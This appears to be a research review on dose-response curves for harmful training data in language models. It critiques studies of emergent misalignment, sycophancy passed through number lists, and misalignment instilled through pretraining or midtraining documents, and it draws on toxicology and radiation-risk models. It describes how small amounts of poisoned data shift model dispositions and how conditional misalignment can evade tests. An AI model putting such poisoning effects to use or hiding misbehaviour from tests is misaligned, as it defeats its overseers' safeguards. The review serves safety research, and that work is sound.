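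Some skills, called emergent abilities, seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. In *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from pass-or-fail scoring. If a task needs ten correct words in a row, a model that improves steadily from 70% to 95% accuracy per word goes from about 3% to about 60% on the whole task.

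A continuous measure is a good first check, but it will not smooth out every jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous measures of error and still found that training runs fell into two distinct groups. They also note that, by Schaeffer's own count, 8% of the test sets with the sharpest jumps still had them under continuous measures. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* reports a jump in both accuracy and the loss, a continuous measure of prediction error.

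Testing for a threshold is harder with dispositions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Emergent Mirage* that alignment has no smooth, calibrated measure. The nearest substitutes are probably a judge's average score and the probability a model assigns to a fixed set of bad answers.

### When noise creates the threshold

Chance can also make the start of a curve look flat. Suppose the background rate is zero and the true rate of bad answers rises in a straight line, reaching 1% at a 5% share. With 141 independent answers, the equivalent of three runs in the earlier example, the chance of seeing no bad ones at a 5% share is 0.99¹⁴¹, or 24%. If the developer also tests shares of 1% and 2% with 141 answers each, all three doses will show no bad answers about one time in ten. A 25% share would then produce about 7 bad answers, and the graph would look like a hockey stick with its breakpoint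 above 5%.

Relying on statistical significance makes researchers far more likely to mistake a straight line for a threshold. A dose must produce at least 6 bad answers in 141 to differ significantly from a clean control group of the same size. In this example, a 5% share reaches that number in fewer than 1 in 200 experiments, and a 25% share does in about 70% of them. So a straight line would usually produce no significant effect at 5% and a significant effect at 25%.

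### The claim of a threshold at 50% correct data

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* reports that models need at least 50% correct data to perform reliably. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the examples correct. For every subject except code, they built separate sets for obvious and subtle errors.

The paper is inconsistent about how much incorrect data it takes to cause harm. According to the abstract, 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically worsens a model's answers on the subject of that data but leaves its moral alignment intact. In the results section, the effect of the same amounts on both is described as insignificant. According to the conclusion, both drop dramatically at 10%, but according to a figure caption, the first noticeable effect on moral alignment comes above 75%.

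The coding results don't need a threshold. A straight line in log-odds, −4.0 + 4.2 × share, comes close to all five:

| Incorrect share of training data | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor or dangerous answers, measured | 3% | 5% | 10% | 29% | 49% |
| Poor or dangerous answers, from the line | 2.7% | 5% | 13% | 30% | 45% |

The test had 100 questions, so chance alone could easily explain the gaps between the two rows. The model trained on 10% incorrect code did no worse than GPT-4o without fine-tuning, which scored 4%.

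The results for moral alignment look more like a threshold. The judge classed none of the model's answers as evil when obvious financial errors made up 10, 25 or 50% of the training data, but it classed 9.5% as evil at a 75% share and 22.5% at 90%. These percentages seem to come from only about 40 answers each, since 9 out of 40 is 22.5% and 4 out of 42 is 9.5%. Finding no evil answers among 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. A straight line in log-odds through the results at 75% and 90% predicts a rate of 1.9% at a 50% share, and at that rate a sample of 40 would contain no evil answers nearly half the time.

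The claim of harm at 10% has a different weakness. The researchers trained no model on entirely correct data, and their graphs use the original GPT-4o in its place. In finance, 89 of the original model's 100 answers earned the top grade, compared with 16 after training on data with 10% obvious errors and 17 with 50%. In law, the number fell from 78 to 9 with 10% errors and 6 with 50%. If the errors had caused the drop, five times as many should have made it much worse. Fine-tuning itself is more likely to be the cause, perhaps because the model copied the style of the training answers.

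The researchers ran three seeds per setting but do not report how much the results varied. Their table of moral alignment for health repeats the finance figures line for line, so readers can't check the health results. I would not use the 50% figure to set a limit for any of the four subjects.

### The claim of a sharp transition at 250 examples

*Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) studied sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false statements) in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The researchers trained one copy to be sycophantic and had it write lists of random numbers. They trained a second copy to correct users, then fine-tuned it on 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 of those lists. At 250 lists, its sycophancy rate rose by more than 50 points to about 94%, and it stayed within about 10 points of that level at higher doses. The paper calls this a sharp phase transition.

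Only one of the seven doses lies below the supposed transition, and none lies between 100 and 250 lists. The S-shaped curve from the beginning of this reference has no break, but it can rise from 5% to 95% of its maximum effect over that interval if its steepness n is about 6.4. Runs at 130, 160, 190 and 220 lists would show whether the rise is gradual.

The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars either. If 30% of runs became sycophantic at 100 lists, a researcher who did only one run at that dose would have a 70% chance of missing the effect.

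Two measurement choices add to the doubt. Vir and Bhatnagar define the breaking point as the smallest dose at which sycophancy exceeds that of the original GPT-2 by 5%. Their own control models, trained on equally many lists from the original GPT-2, would be a better baseline, because training on number lists from any source might undo the earlier training to correct users. They also judged sycophancy with a small model that measures how similar two sentences are, and such models can rate a sentence and its negation as similar. The experiment suggests that something changes between 100 and 250 lists, but it can't show how abruptly.

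### Runs that split into two groups

A stronger test of a real discontinuity is to repeat the training many times at each of several closely spaced doses. Suppose the average rate of bad answers at some dose is 50%. Every run may be near 50%, in which case the runs shift together as the dose grows. Or half the runs may be near 0% and half near 100%, which would mean that each model either acquires the disposition or doesn't. Three runs per dose aren't enough to distinguish these cases reliably, because even if runs are equally likely to fall in either group, all three will land in the same one a quarter of the time.

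Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to random values and trained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, with 80 runs per dose. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near 0% because the models did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at or above 25%, the score for guessing. When the questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 runs scored around or above the guessing level.

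The split at 10% remained when the researchers measured the skill by loss instead of accuracy. They checked it with Hartigan's dip test, which compares the results with the best-fitting single-peaked distribution. If the true distribution had a single peak, a gap as large as theirs would arise less than once in 1,000 times. At 5%, the loss revealed groups that the accuracy scores had hidden. Ordinary language-modelling loss showed a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, so the split was specific to the skill.

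In a second experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. When 10% of these other sentences favoured the correct rule, average accuracy on new sentences jumped from near 0% to 80%, but individual runs fell into two groups, one at 0% and the other at 80% to 100%. Some runs learned the wrong rule even when all of the other sentences favoured the correct one.

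These results are good evidence for a real switch inside each model, but not for a sharp threshold in the dose, because the proportion of runs that switch can rise gradually. Zhao and colleagues argue that most sudden jumps arise this way. The chance of success changes smoothly, but a graph with one run per dose makes the change look sudden. If the threshold were sharp, no run just below the breakpoint would switch, however many runs the researcher added. Even if 80 out of 80 runs failed to switch, the true switching rate could still be almost 4%.

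For dispositions there are only hints of such splits, including the uneven results of identical runs in the German and Hitler-persona experiments. If runs of the developer's training recipe split in this way, their average rate won't match the rate of any individual chatbot, so each finished model needs its own test.

### The best candidate for a real threshold

The strongest evidence for a threshold in the share of training data concerns memorised facts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* describes models with 70 million parameters trained on web text mixed with invented biographies. The researchers then asked for details such as birthplaces, for which guessing gives about 0.4% correct answers. The results are averages over three seeds:

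| Share of biographies | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Several of the objections to the other two experiments do not apply to this one. The doses are evenly spaced, three of them show no effect, and above 25% the runs differ by only about 3 points. Longer training did not remove the flat part of the curve. At a 20% share, accuracy stayed near zero even after 16 times as much training, when the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. In models with 410 million parameters, trained on a larger set of biographies, accuracy rose from almost zero at a 30% share to about 80% at a 40% share.

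Still, the rise in the smaller models is gradual once it begins. Accuracy at a 25% share is 0.8%, already twice the guessing rate, and it climbs steadily over the next four doses. The experiment also cannot show whether learning is impossible at the smallest shares, where the curve is flat, or takes longer than anyone has tried. As the share fell from 80% to 40%, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to 1/share, and below 40% it grew much faster.

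The researchers argue that the threshold arises because a small model has limited capacity and gains more from learning general web text than from storing rare biographies. They prove that an idealised learner with limited capacity would have such a threshold. A disposition such as recklessness may take up far less capacity than 320,000 biographies, so it is doubtful that the same threshold would protect the developer.

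### Sudden changes during training

Some reports of phase transitions in fine-tuning concern training time instead of dose. A researcher trains one model on bad data and tests saved copies (checkpoints) from different stages of training. Each checkpoint has seen a few more bad examples than the one before, so this gives many closely spaced points without training a separate model for each. But all the checkpoints come from one run, so the researcher can't tell whether a run with another seed would change at the same point. The learning rate may also vary during the run, so equal numbers of examples need not be equal doses.

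The workshop paper *Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested every checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on medical and mathematical data with varying degrees of misalignment. In the medical runs, the model began inventing facts early and showed other bad behaviour only after a clear delay. This fits the WHO's point that each effect can have its own threshold dose.

Rao and colleagues looked for a sharp transition that Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They trained only a small set of added weights and checked every five steps whether those weights had abruptly changed direction. They found such a change at about step 200 of the first round but not in the later rounds. At intervals, they also scored 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions. They conclude that sudden changes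 in the weights do not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour.

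## Below the smallest dose tested: linear or threshold

Some of the doses that matter most are too small to test. Suppose the developer's chatbot gives reckless advice in 1% of its replies after training on clean data, and a few bad examples add one more such reply in 10,000. Detecting that rise 80% of the time would take about 16 million independent replies from each model, and a great many training runs. In practice, researchers have to estimate the effect of such a dose from results at higher doses, and the estimate depends on the shape they assume for the curve below those doses.

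Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976), in *Fundamental carcinogenic processes*, argued that an estimate for a dose a thousandth of the smallest practical test dose is as arbitrary as the interpolation rule used to make it, unless that rule follows from some knowledge of how the agent works. Toxicologists therefore argue about mechanism, and where they don't know it, regulators choose a default.

### A straight line or a safety factor

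For chemicals that cause cancer, regulators usually assume that there is no threshold and draw a straight line from the benchmark dose, or its lower limit, down to zero:

extra risk = BMR × d / BMDL

If the BMDL for a 10% extra risk of reckless advice is a 20% share, the line gives an extra risk of 1% at the developer's 2% share. To keep the extra risk below one in 10,000, the developer would have to keep the share below 0.02%, or one bad example in 5,000.

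For most other kinds of harm, regulators instead assume a threshold and divide the BMDL, perhaps by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the test animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Dividing by 100 would turn the 20% share into a limit of 0.2%, or 12 examples in 6,000. This method doesn't estimate the risk at 0.2%, or at the developer's 2%. *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* (White, Cote and colleagues, 2008) counts the lack of an estimate as the method's main advantage, because it makes clear that any extrapolation to low doses is uncertain.

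Extrapolating in a straight line gives a strict limit even when no effect is found in an experiment. Crump and colleagues imagined a test in which a substance made up 10% of the animals' diet and the extra cancer risk was below 1%. On a straight line from that result, keeping the risk below one in 100 million means limiting the substance to 100 parts per billion in food. If a model gives no bad answers among 3,000 at a 10% share, the rate at that share is at most about 0.1%. To keep the rate below one in a million, the developer would then have to limit the share to 0.01%, which is less than one example in its whole training set.

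### Adding to a process already under way

The main argument for a straight line at low doses is that cancer also occurs without the chemical under study. Crump and colleagues noted that about one American in five developed cancer, and that tumours caused by chemicals generally look the same as any others. A new carcinogen probably speeds up a process already under way.

Let f(x) be the response when that process runs at intensity x, and let b be its background intensity, in the same units as the dose. Adding a small dose d gives

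f(b + d) = f(b) + d × f′(b) + ½d² × f″(b) + …

where f′(b) is the slope of the curve at b. When d is small enough, the terms in d² and higher powers are negligible, so

f(b + d) − f(b) ≈ d × f′(b)

The rise is therefore proportional to the dose as long as the curve is already climbing at b, whatever its shape elsewhere.

The late-rising curve from the earlier comparison, 1 − exp(−5.545x³), is almost flat near zero. The table shows how many extra bad answers per million this curve predicts with and without a background.

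| Added share of bad data | No background | Background equal to a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44 | 4,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.04 | 340 |
| 0.02% | 0.00004 | 33 |

Without a background, cutting the dose tenfold cuts the effect a thousandfold. With the background, it cuts the effect only about tenfold.

Crump and colleagues also calculated how far the straight stretch extends if a cell turns cancerous after several random events. Up to the dose that doubles the background rate, the true rate is at most 18% higher than a straight line with the curve's initial slope would predict. A line drawn down from a high test dose can be much less accurate. It overstates the effect of small doses by a factor of at most 2.5 if the test dose raised the rate to five times the background, but by a factor of up to 22 if the rise was 100 times the background. Insecure code raised GPT-4o's misalignment rate from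 0% to 20%. With a background rate that low, these cancer models would put almost no limit on the error, even if they applied.

The argument holds only if the chemical acts on the same process that causes the background cases, since otherwise b is zero for that chemical, and if the background is already above any threshold in that process. Crump and colleagues replied to the second point that, because a tumour starts from a single cell, any threshold would apply to individual cells and differ between them. Some cells would then be close enough to their thresholds for a tiny dose to have an effect.

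### When individuals have different thresholds

A human population's response can rise smoothly even if each person has a sharp threshold, just as the average over training runs can when their thresholds differ. White and colleagues report that almost all of the 17 experts at a 2007 workshop preferred a straight line without a threshold as the default for both cancer and other diseases. The majority also pointed to large studies of fine particles, ozone, lead and second-hand smoke, which had found no evident thresholds in human populations. A small minority had reservations because the body can repair or reverse some damage.

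But smoothing doesn't always remove a threshold. If everyone's threshold lies between 5 and 40 units, the population has a threshold at 5. The population's threshold disappears only if some people have thresholds close to zero.

In *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Noncancer Responses Is Not Generally Appropriate* (2009), the toxicologist Lorenz Rhomberg objected that variation makes a curve broader without making it straight. He argued that many separate factors affect a person's sensitivity. If these factors multiply one another, thresholds follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve.

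The practical consequence depends on how wide the distribution is. Suppose the individuals are training runs, each with its own threshold, and the median threshold is a 20% share. About two-thirds of the thresholds are within a factor of 2 of that median in the narrow distribution below, and within a factor of 10 in the wide one.

| Share of bad data | Straight line | Narrow lognormal | Wide lognormal |
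|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% of runs affected | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 5% | 0.04% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 0.5% | 1 in 65 billion | 2.3% |

Rhomberg is right that neither lognormal curve is straight, but that doesn't make small doses safe. The wide curve stays above the straight line down to a share of about 0.004%, which is less than one example in the developer's set, so assuming a straight line is not always cautious. Estimating how much runs differ would be more useful than arguing about linearity in general.

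### The objections to additivity

Rhomberg also called the argument from background circular, because its conclusion that the disease has no threshold rests on the assumption that the underlying process has none. In *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011) set out three conditions that the argument requires for diseases other than cancer. The background cases must arise in the same way as the cases that high doses cause. Some healthy people must be on the edge of illness, with others only slightly further away. Even a tiny dose must shift the internal state that determines who falls ill.

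They consider this unlikely for most such diseases, because the body corrects small disturbances. They argue that if the assumption held for everything, a millionth of a gram of aspirin would cause stomach bleeding in some people. They find the assumption more plausible for chemicals that damage DNA, because a cell with a single mutation can grow into a tumour.

Burke, Dominici and colleagues (2009) answered Rhomberg's letter on behalf of the workshop's organisers in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Non-Cancer Responses*. They accepted that biologists still know little about how most chemicals act in detail. They kept the straight line as a default for protecting public health where there is no evidence against it, and cited the human studies again.

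The two sides also disagree about whether those studies can detect a threshold. Researchers often estimate people's exposure to air pollution from a central monitoring station, so many of the individual estimates are wrong. Rhomberg and colleagues cited simulations in which errors of a realistic size made a strict threshold look like a straight line. Burke and colleagues cited statistical methods that can find thresholds despite such errors. Rhomberg and colleagues replied that one of those methods wrongly chose a straight line in 10% to 48% of cases in the simulations used to test it.

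This last dispute hardly affects controlled training experiments, where the researcher sets the dose. It would matter to anyone comparing existing models by the estimated amount of some kind of text in their pretraining data.

Even if the curve is straight near zero, its slope there may be very different from the slope of a line drawn from the benchmark dose to zero. In the example with a background equal to a 10% share, the benchmark dose for a 10% extra risk is an added share of about 17%. A line from that point to zero gives an extra risk of 1.2% at an added share of 2%, about three times the true figure. With no background, the corresponding line gives about 170 times the true risk at 2%. The argument from background is therefore little help in judging how large the risk is until someone has estimated the background.

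### Feedback, thresholds and curves that dip

Some biological circuits can produce real thresholds, but proportional feedback, one of several circuits in living cells that Zhang and colleagues modelled, does not. In this circuit, a cell's defence grows with the current disturbance. The defence can never cancel the disturbance completely, because it would switch off if the disturbance were gone. The dose-response curve therefore has a very small slope at low doses.

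In integral feedback, the strength of the defence depends on the disturbance added up over time. The defence keeps growing until the cell is exactly back to normal, so there is a true threshold at the dose where the defence reaches its maximum. Yeast cells appear to work this way when they adjust to salty surroundings. Zhang and colleagues consider knowledge of such circuits better evidence for a threshold than the shape of a fitted curve.

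Some circuits respond directly to the stressor and can overcompensate, so that a low dose leaves the cell with less of the harmful change than no dose. Toxicologists call this kind of benefit hormesis. Others worry about the opposite case, in which low doses of chemicals that interfere with hormones do harm that tests at higher doses don't reveal. Zoeller, Bergman and colleagues (2014), in *A path forward in the debate over health impacts*, describe how a major review of low-dose effects drew a critical editorial and then a rebuttal.

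They argue that critics tend to describe hormones as a system that keeps the adult body stable, but that hormones also shape the developing brain and set levels that the body later maintains. A disturbance during development can therefore change what counts as normal. Pretraining seems closer to development than to adult regulation, since a model in pretraining has no established state to return to.

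German answers became more common and then less common as the share of targeted data increased. The peak came at a substantial share, so this curve is not evidence that very small doses have unusual effects.

### The linear rule in radiation protection

Radiation protection has relied for decades on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, in proportion to the dose. US rules require nuclear plant operators and other users of radioactive material to keep exposure below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

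In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk and the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The Department of Energy has since dropped ALARA from its own rules. The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called it potentially the most significant revision of these standards since 1991.

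The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* would replace ALARA with a graded approach, in which the required measures depend on the dose. The agency argues that the linear model can lead to excessive caution at very low doses, and that ALARA leaves too much to subjective judgement. It expects the changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. The basic dose limits would stay, but workers could exceed some annual limits under a planned extension if they stayed within multi-year limits.

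According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the NRC's proposal keeps the linear model rather than replacing it with a threshold, but narrows where the model applies. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the agency of confirming the science behind the model while weakening the protection based on it. The American Institute of Physics reported that the final rules were due in November 2026.

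The question remains open partly because low doses are hard to study. Below a few hundred millirem, it is much harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

In this case, choosing which curve to assume is separate from deciding how much to spend on reducing a small risk, and the developer faces the same two decisions. If the curve is a straight line, removing a bad example brings the same benefit whether 120 remain or 12. A developer could accept that and still stop filtering at 12, without believing in a threshold, because finding the last few costs more than removing them is worth.

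### Does training start from zero?

For training data, the argument for additivity is that the model has already learned related habits from web text, which contains many stories and discussions about AIs that deceive or harm people, and a lot of bad advice from humans. Targeted examples may add to those habits, in which case b is above zero before fine-tuning starts. A measured background rate of 0% doesn't rule this out.

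Additivity also requires the new examples to act through the same process as the old ones. The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o is some evidence for this, because both bad code and bad health advice increased its activation. The cue-dependent habits in Clarke and colleagues' experiments are some evidence against it. If nothing in the earlier data links the name Michael to German, new examples of that link have no background to add to, and the low end of the curve could be very flat.

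A second argument comes from how language models produce text. They assign a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities never reach exactly zero. Suppose a bad answer has probability p, and a small dose raises its log-odds by c × d. Then

rise in the rate ≈ c × d × p × (1 − p)

This is a straight line at low doses, but its slope depends on the background rate, p. If a dose raises the log-odds by 0.1, a prompt with a 5% background rate gains about half a percentage point. A prompt with a background rate of one in 10,000 gains only one extra bad answer per 100,000. A curve with no threshold can therefore be nearly flat for behaviour that was already rare.

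The way a developer runs the model can create a threshold. Many systems can be set to always choose the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random. A small shift in the probabilities then doesn't change the output on a given prompt until a different token becomes the most likely. Different prompts would reach that point at different doses, so the average response over many prompts could still rise smoothly, as it can across a group of people with different thresholds.

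These arguments have yet to be tested, and counting bad answers won't settle them because the predicted effects are too small. A better measure at low doses is the probability that each model assigns to a fixed set of bad answers, compared with the probability assigned by models from several training runs on clean data alone. Researchers would still have to check at higher doses that this probability predicts what the model writes.

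A researcher could test additivity by training copies of a model on different amounts of one kind of bad data, so that each has a different background, and then training every copy on the same small doses of another kind. The results would show whether the curve is steeper where the background is higher. Crump and colleagues suggested a similar test with animals from strains that often develop cancer. Comparisons of filtered and unfiltered pretraining data are also relevant, but they usually change the background without adding a series of small doses.

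A researcher who already has models trained at a few low doses could test the formula with p without any extra training. They would sort the test prompts by background rate, p, and check whether the rise above that rate is proportional to p × (1 − p). They could also run the same models once with random sampling and once always choosing the most likely token, to see whether the second setting creates thresholds on individual prompts.

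### What could flatten the low end

Regularisation, which penalises large weights or large changes to a model, is one reason to expect a flatter curve. Whether it creates a threshold depends on the penalty. Suppose the targeted data pushes a weight from zero towards a value s, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the penalty grows with the square of the weight, training minimises

½(w − s)² + ½λw²

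and the weight ends up at

w = s / (1 + λ)

Weight decay, the most common form of regularisation, pulls weights back in proportion to their size. This makes the effect of every push smaller but never zero, so, like proportional feedback in a cell, it should reduce the slope without creating a threshold. A penalty that grows with the weight's absolute size, λ|w|, does create a threshold, because the weight stays at exactly zero until the size of the push, s, exceeds λ.

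The test is to repeat a series of small doses with no penalty, the usual penalty and a much stronger one. A flat stretch that grows longer as the penalty gets stronger would support a threshold, but a curve that only becomes less steep would not.

Corrective training after the targeted data could either weaken the effect of a small dose or create a threshold. A fixed set of good examples may cancel most of the effect but leave a little behind. A developer who keeps adding good examples until the chatbot passes a test comes closer to integral feedback, which could produce a true threshold on that test. The threshold would hold only for behaviour that the test can detect, which may not include conditional misalignment.

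To find out, a researcher could train models at several small doses and give each the same amount of corrective data. A second set of models would get corrective training until they all reached the same score. The researcher would need to test both sets on prompts not used to decide when to stop, including some with cues from the targeted data.

Another possibility is that isolated bad examples have no lasting effect. With batches of 60, six bad examples in the developer's set could affect at most six of the 100 training steps. The clean steps in between might undo the effect of each bad example before the next one appears.

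Forgetting alone does not produce a threshold, however. Suppose each targeted example adds a push of size a, and each later clean step keeps a fraction r of it. The total left at the end is

a × (rᵗ¹ + rᵗ² + …)

where t1, t2 and so on are the numbers of clean steps after each example. If the examples are spread evenly through training, twice as many leave about twice the effect, so the line is still straight. A threshold would need something more, such as pushes that reinforce one another only when they come close together.

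The evidence is mixed on whether targeted examples need others in the same batch to have an effect. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, 500 targeted examples worked in large batches but not in small ones, which fits this idea. Souly and colleagues' results for densely packed batches are evidence against it. The two groups studied different behaviours at different stages of training, and changing the batch size also changes the number of training steps.

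A cleaner experiment would use the same targeted examples, batch size, learning rate and number of steps in every run. In half the runs, each batch would contain at most one targeted example. In the other half, the examples would arrive in small groups spread across training, so that their average timing stayed the same. Repeating this with 5, 10, 20 and 40 examples would show whether the effects of isolated examples add up or vanish. If they add up, the total effect should roughly double each time the number of examples doubles, even while the chatbot's visible answers don't change.

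## Instilling a disposition early: doses in pretraining and midtraining

The developer trains the model on 120 reckless answers after it has already learned from a very large body of text, and may train it again afterwards. The effect of a dose depends on the training that comes before and after it, and this matters most for targeted data added early, during pretraining or midtraining.

Later steps can reverse the direction of an effect. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum full of toxic discussion. They raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two seeds at each step. Models that had seen more 4chan posts wrote more toxic text. The researchers then steered the models by shifting their activations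 away from a "toxic" direction as they wrote. With steering, toxicity first fell and then rose as the share of 4chan posts increased, and models that had seen some toxic posts wrote less toxic text than models that had seen none. Li and colleagues think that a model with more exposure represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes toxicity easier to steer away from.

### A surface instead of a curve

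When researchers add targeted data at two stages, the response rate P depends on both the early dose e and the later dose l. Plotted against both doses, P forms a surface. An experiment that varies only the early dose measures one slice of this surface, at whatever later dose the researchers used.

On the simplest surface, the two effects add up in log-odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + f(e) + g(l)

Whatever the shapes of f and g, an early dose in this model multiplies the odds of the behaviour by the same factor at every later dose. If the factor changes with the later dose, the two stages interact, and a curve measured with one post-training recipe may not hold with another. With two doses, the benchmark dose is a line across the map of all the pairs that produce the benchmark response, rather than a single number.

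### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

*Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For another, the researchers removed about 9% of the pretraining data to take out most discussion of AI, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. Two others were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens at each stage, or 5.5 billion in all. One model's documents described AIs that misbehave when the stakes are high, and the other's described AIs that behave well.

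The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. All four models received the same post-training, which combined supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens with training to prefer the better of two answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when it had no system prompt describing its role.

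| Training text | Matched questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% misalignment documents | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% alignment documents | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

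The alignment documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions and mostly survived post-training. The misalignment documents raised the rate by only 6 points on matched questions and not at all on the held-out ones. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did. Like Li and colleagues, the researchers suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target.

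They also tried adding the documents later. Some models saw them only during midtraining, and others only in a short extra stage of a billion tokens at the end, half of which were synthetic documents. Both versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, one-eleventh of the original amount. These are the rates on matched questions:

| Documents added | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
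|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misalignment | Midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misalignment | Extra stage at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Alignment | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Alignment | Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Alignment | Extra stage at the end | 1% | 15% |

Before post-training, the smaller, later doses had the larger effects. The effect of an early dose is therefore hard to judge from its token count without also knowing the training stage and the dose's share of that stage. After post-training, the models given misalignment documents late were still about 10 points worse than the unfiltered model. Adding alignment documents throughout gave the best result, but the extra stage came within 2 points of it with far less data.

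### How little of the curve these models define

The experiment tested two doses of alignment documents added throughout training, zero and about 1%. Two doses can't establish the shape of the dose-response curve, and the rate may already have dropped to 9% at a dose far below 1%. This is worth considering because most models came close to their final rates early in midtraining. The researchers tested them about every 8.4 billion tokens, and by the first test, a model given documents only in midtraining had read roughly 84 million tokens of them. Much less than 500 million might therefore have been enough.

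The misalignment results cover three levels, but only the added 1% is a known amount. Nobody knows how much of the ordinary web text depicts misaligned AIs, and the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI too.

Each full run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which is more than two years on a single chip. This was too much computing for the researchers to repeat runs with other seeds, and their error bars cover only eight ways of wording and ordering the questions. The surprising fall to 27% therefore comes from one model, whose misalignment rate had already dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents had not changed. The researchers have no explanation for that earlier drop. Models given the same kind of documents later in training showed no such benefit. I would want a second run before concluding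 that misalignment documents help.

The question format also makes the higher rates hard to interpret. A model that ignores the content of the two options will choose the misaligned one 50% of the time. The unfiltered model's 45% may therefore reflect indifference as much as a disposition to misbehave. That model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position, which pulls the rate towards 50%.

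### A midtraining dose against a fine-tuning dose

Mapping a surface requires varying both doses. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk can be motivated by a charter, a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns that never mentions price, or by profit, which means choosing the cheapest crew.

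The researchers midtrained models on documents about clerks who follow either the charter or the profit motive, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples of the task. In the basic version, all the examples were ambiguous because both motives led to the same choice of crew. The test used cases where the two motives lead to different choices.

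GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90% of test cases after 190 million tokens of charter midtraining and ambiguous fine-tuning. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew over the one the charter required. The rate fell to 13%. (The paper puts the size of this contrary data at 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens in different places, so the count of examples is the safer measure.)

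The paper presents the wider results as heatmaps, with the midtraining dose along one side and the fine-tuning mix along the other. These are the rates of following the charter for Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters:

| Midtraining documents | 2% of fine-tuning examples favour profit | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, 190 million tokens | 3% | 12% | 78% |
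| Ordinary text only (four models) | 4% to 10% | 26% to 43% | 79% to 85% |
| Charter, 5 million tokens | 5% | 48% | 81% |
| Charter, 19 million tokens | 6% | 46% | 88% |
| Charter, 50 million tokens | 8% | 62% | 89% |
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 5% | 75% | 91% |

Midtraining changes the rate by 63 points in the middle column but by almost nothing in the left-hand column. In every row, moving from 2% of fine-tuning examples on one side to 2% on the other changes the rate by at least 75 points. The rate therefore depends strongly on the fine-tuning data, and midtraining affects it only where that data leaves the choice open.

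In the GLM results, the two effects do not add up in log-odds. With ambiguous examples, charter midtraining raised the rate of following the charter from 37% to 90%, multiplying the odds by about 15. With 2% of examples favouring profit, it raised the rate from 5% to 13%, multiplying the odds by about 3. If the factor had stayed at 15, the second rate would have risen to about 45%.

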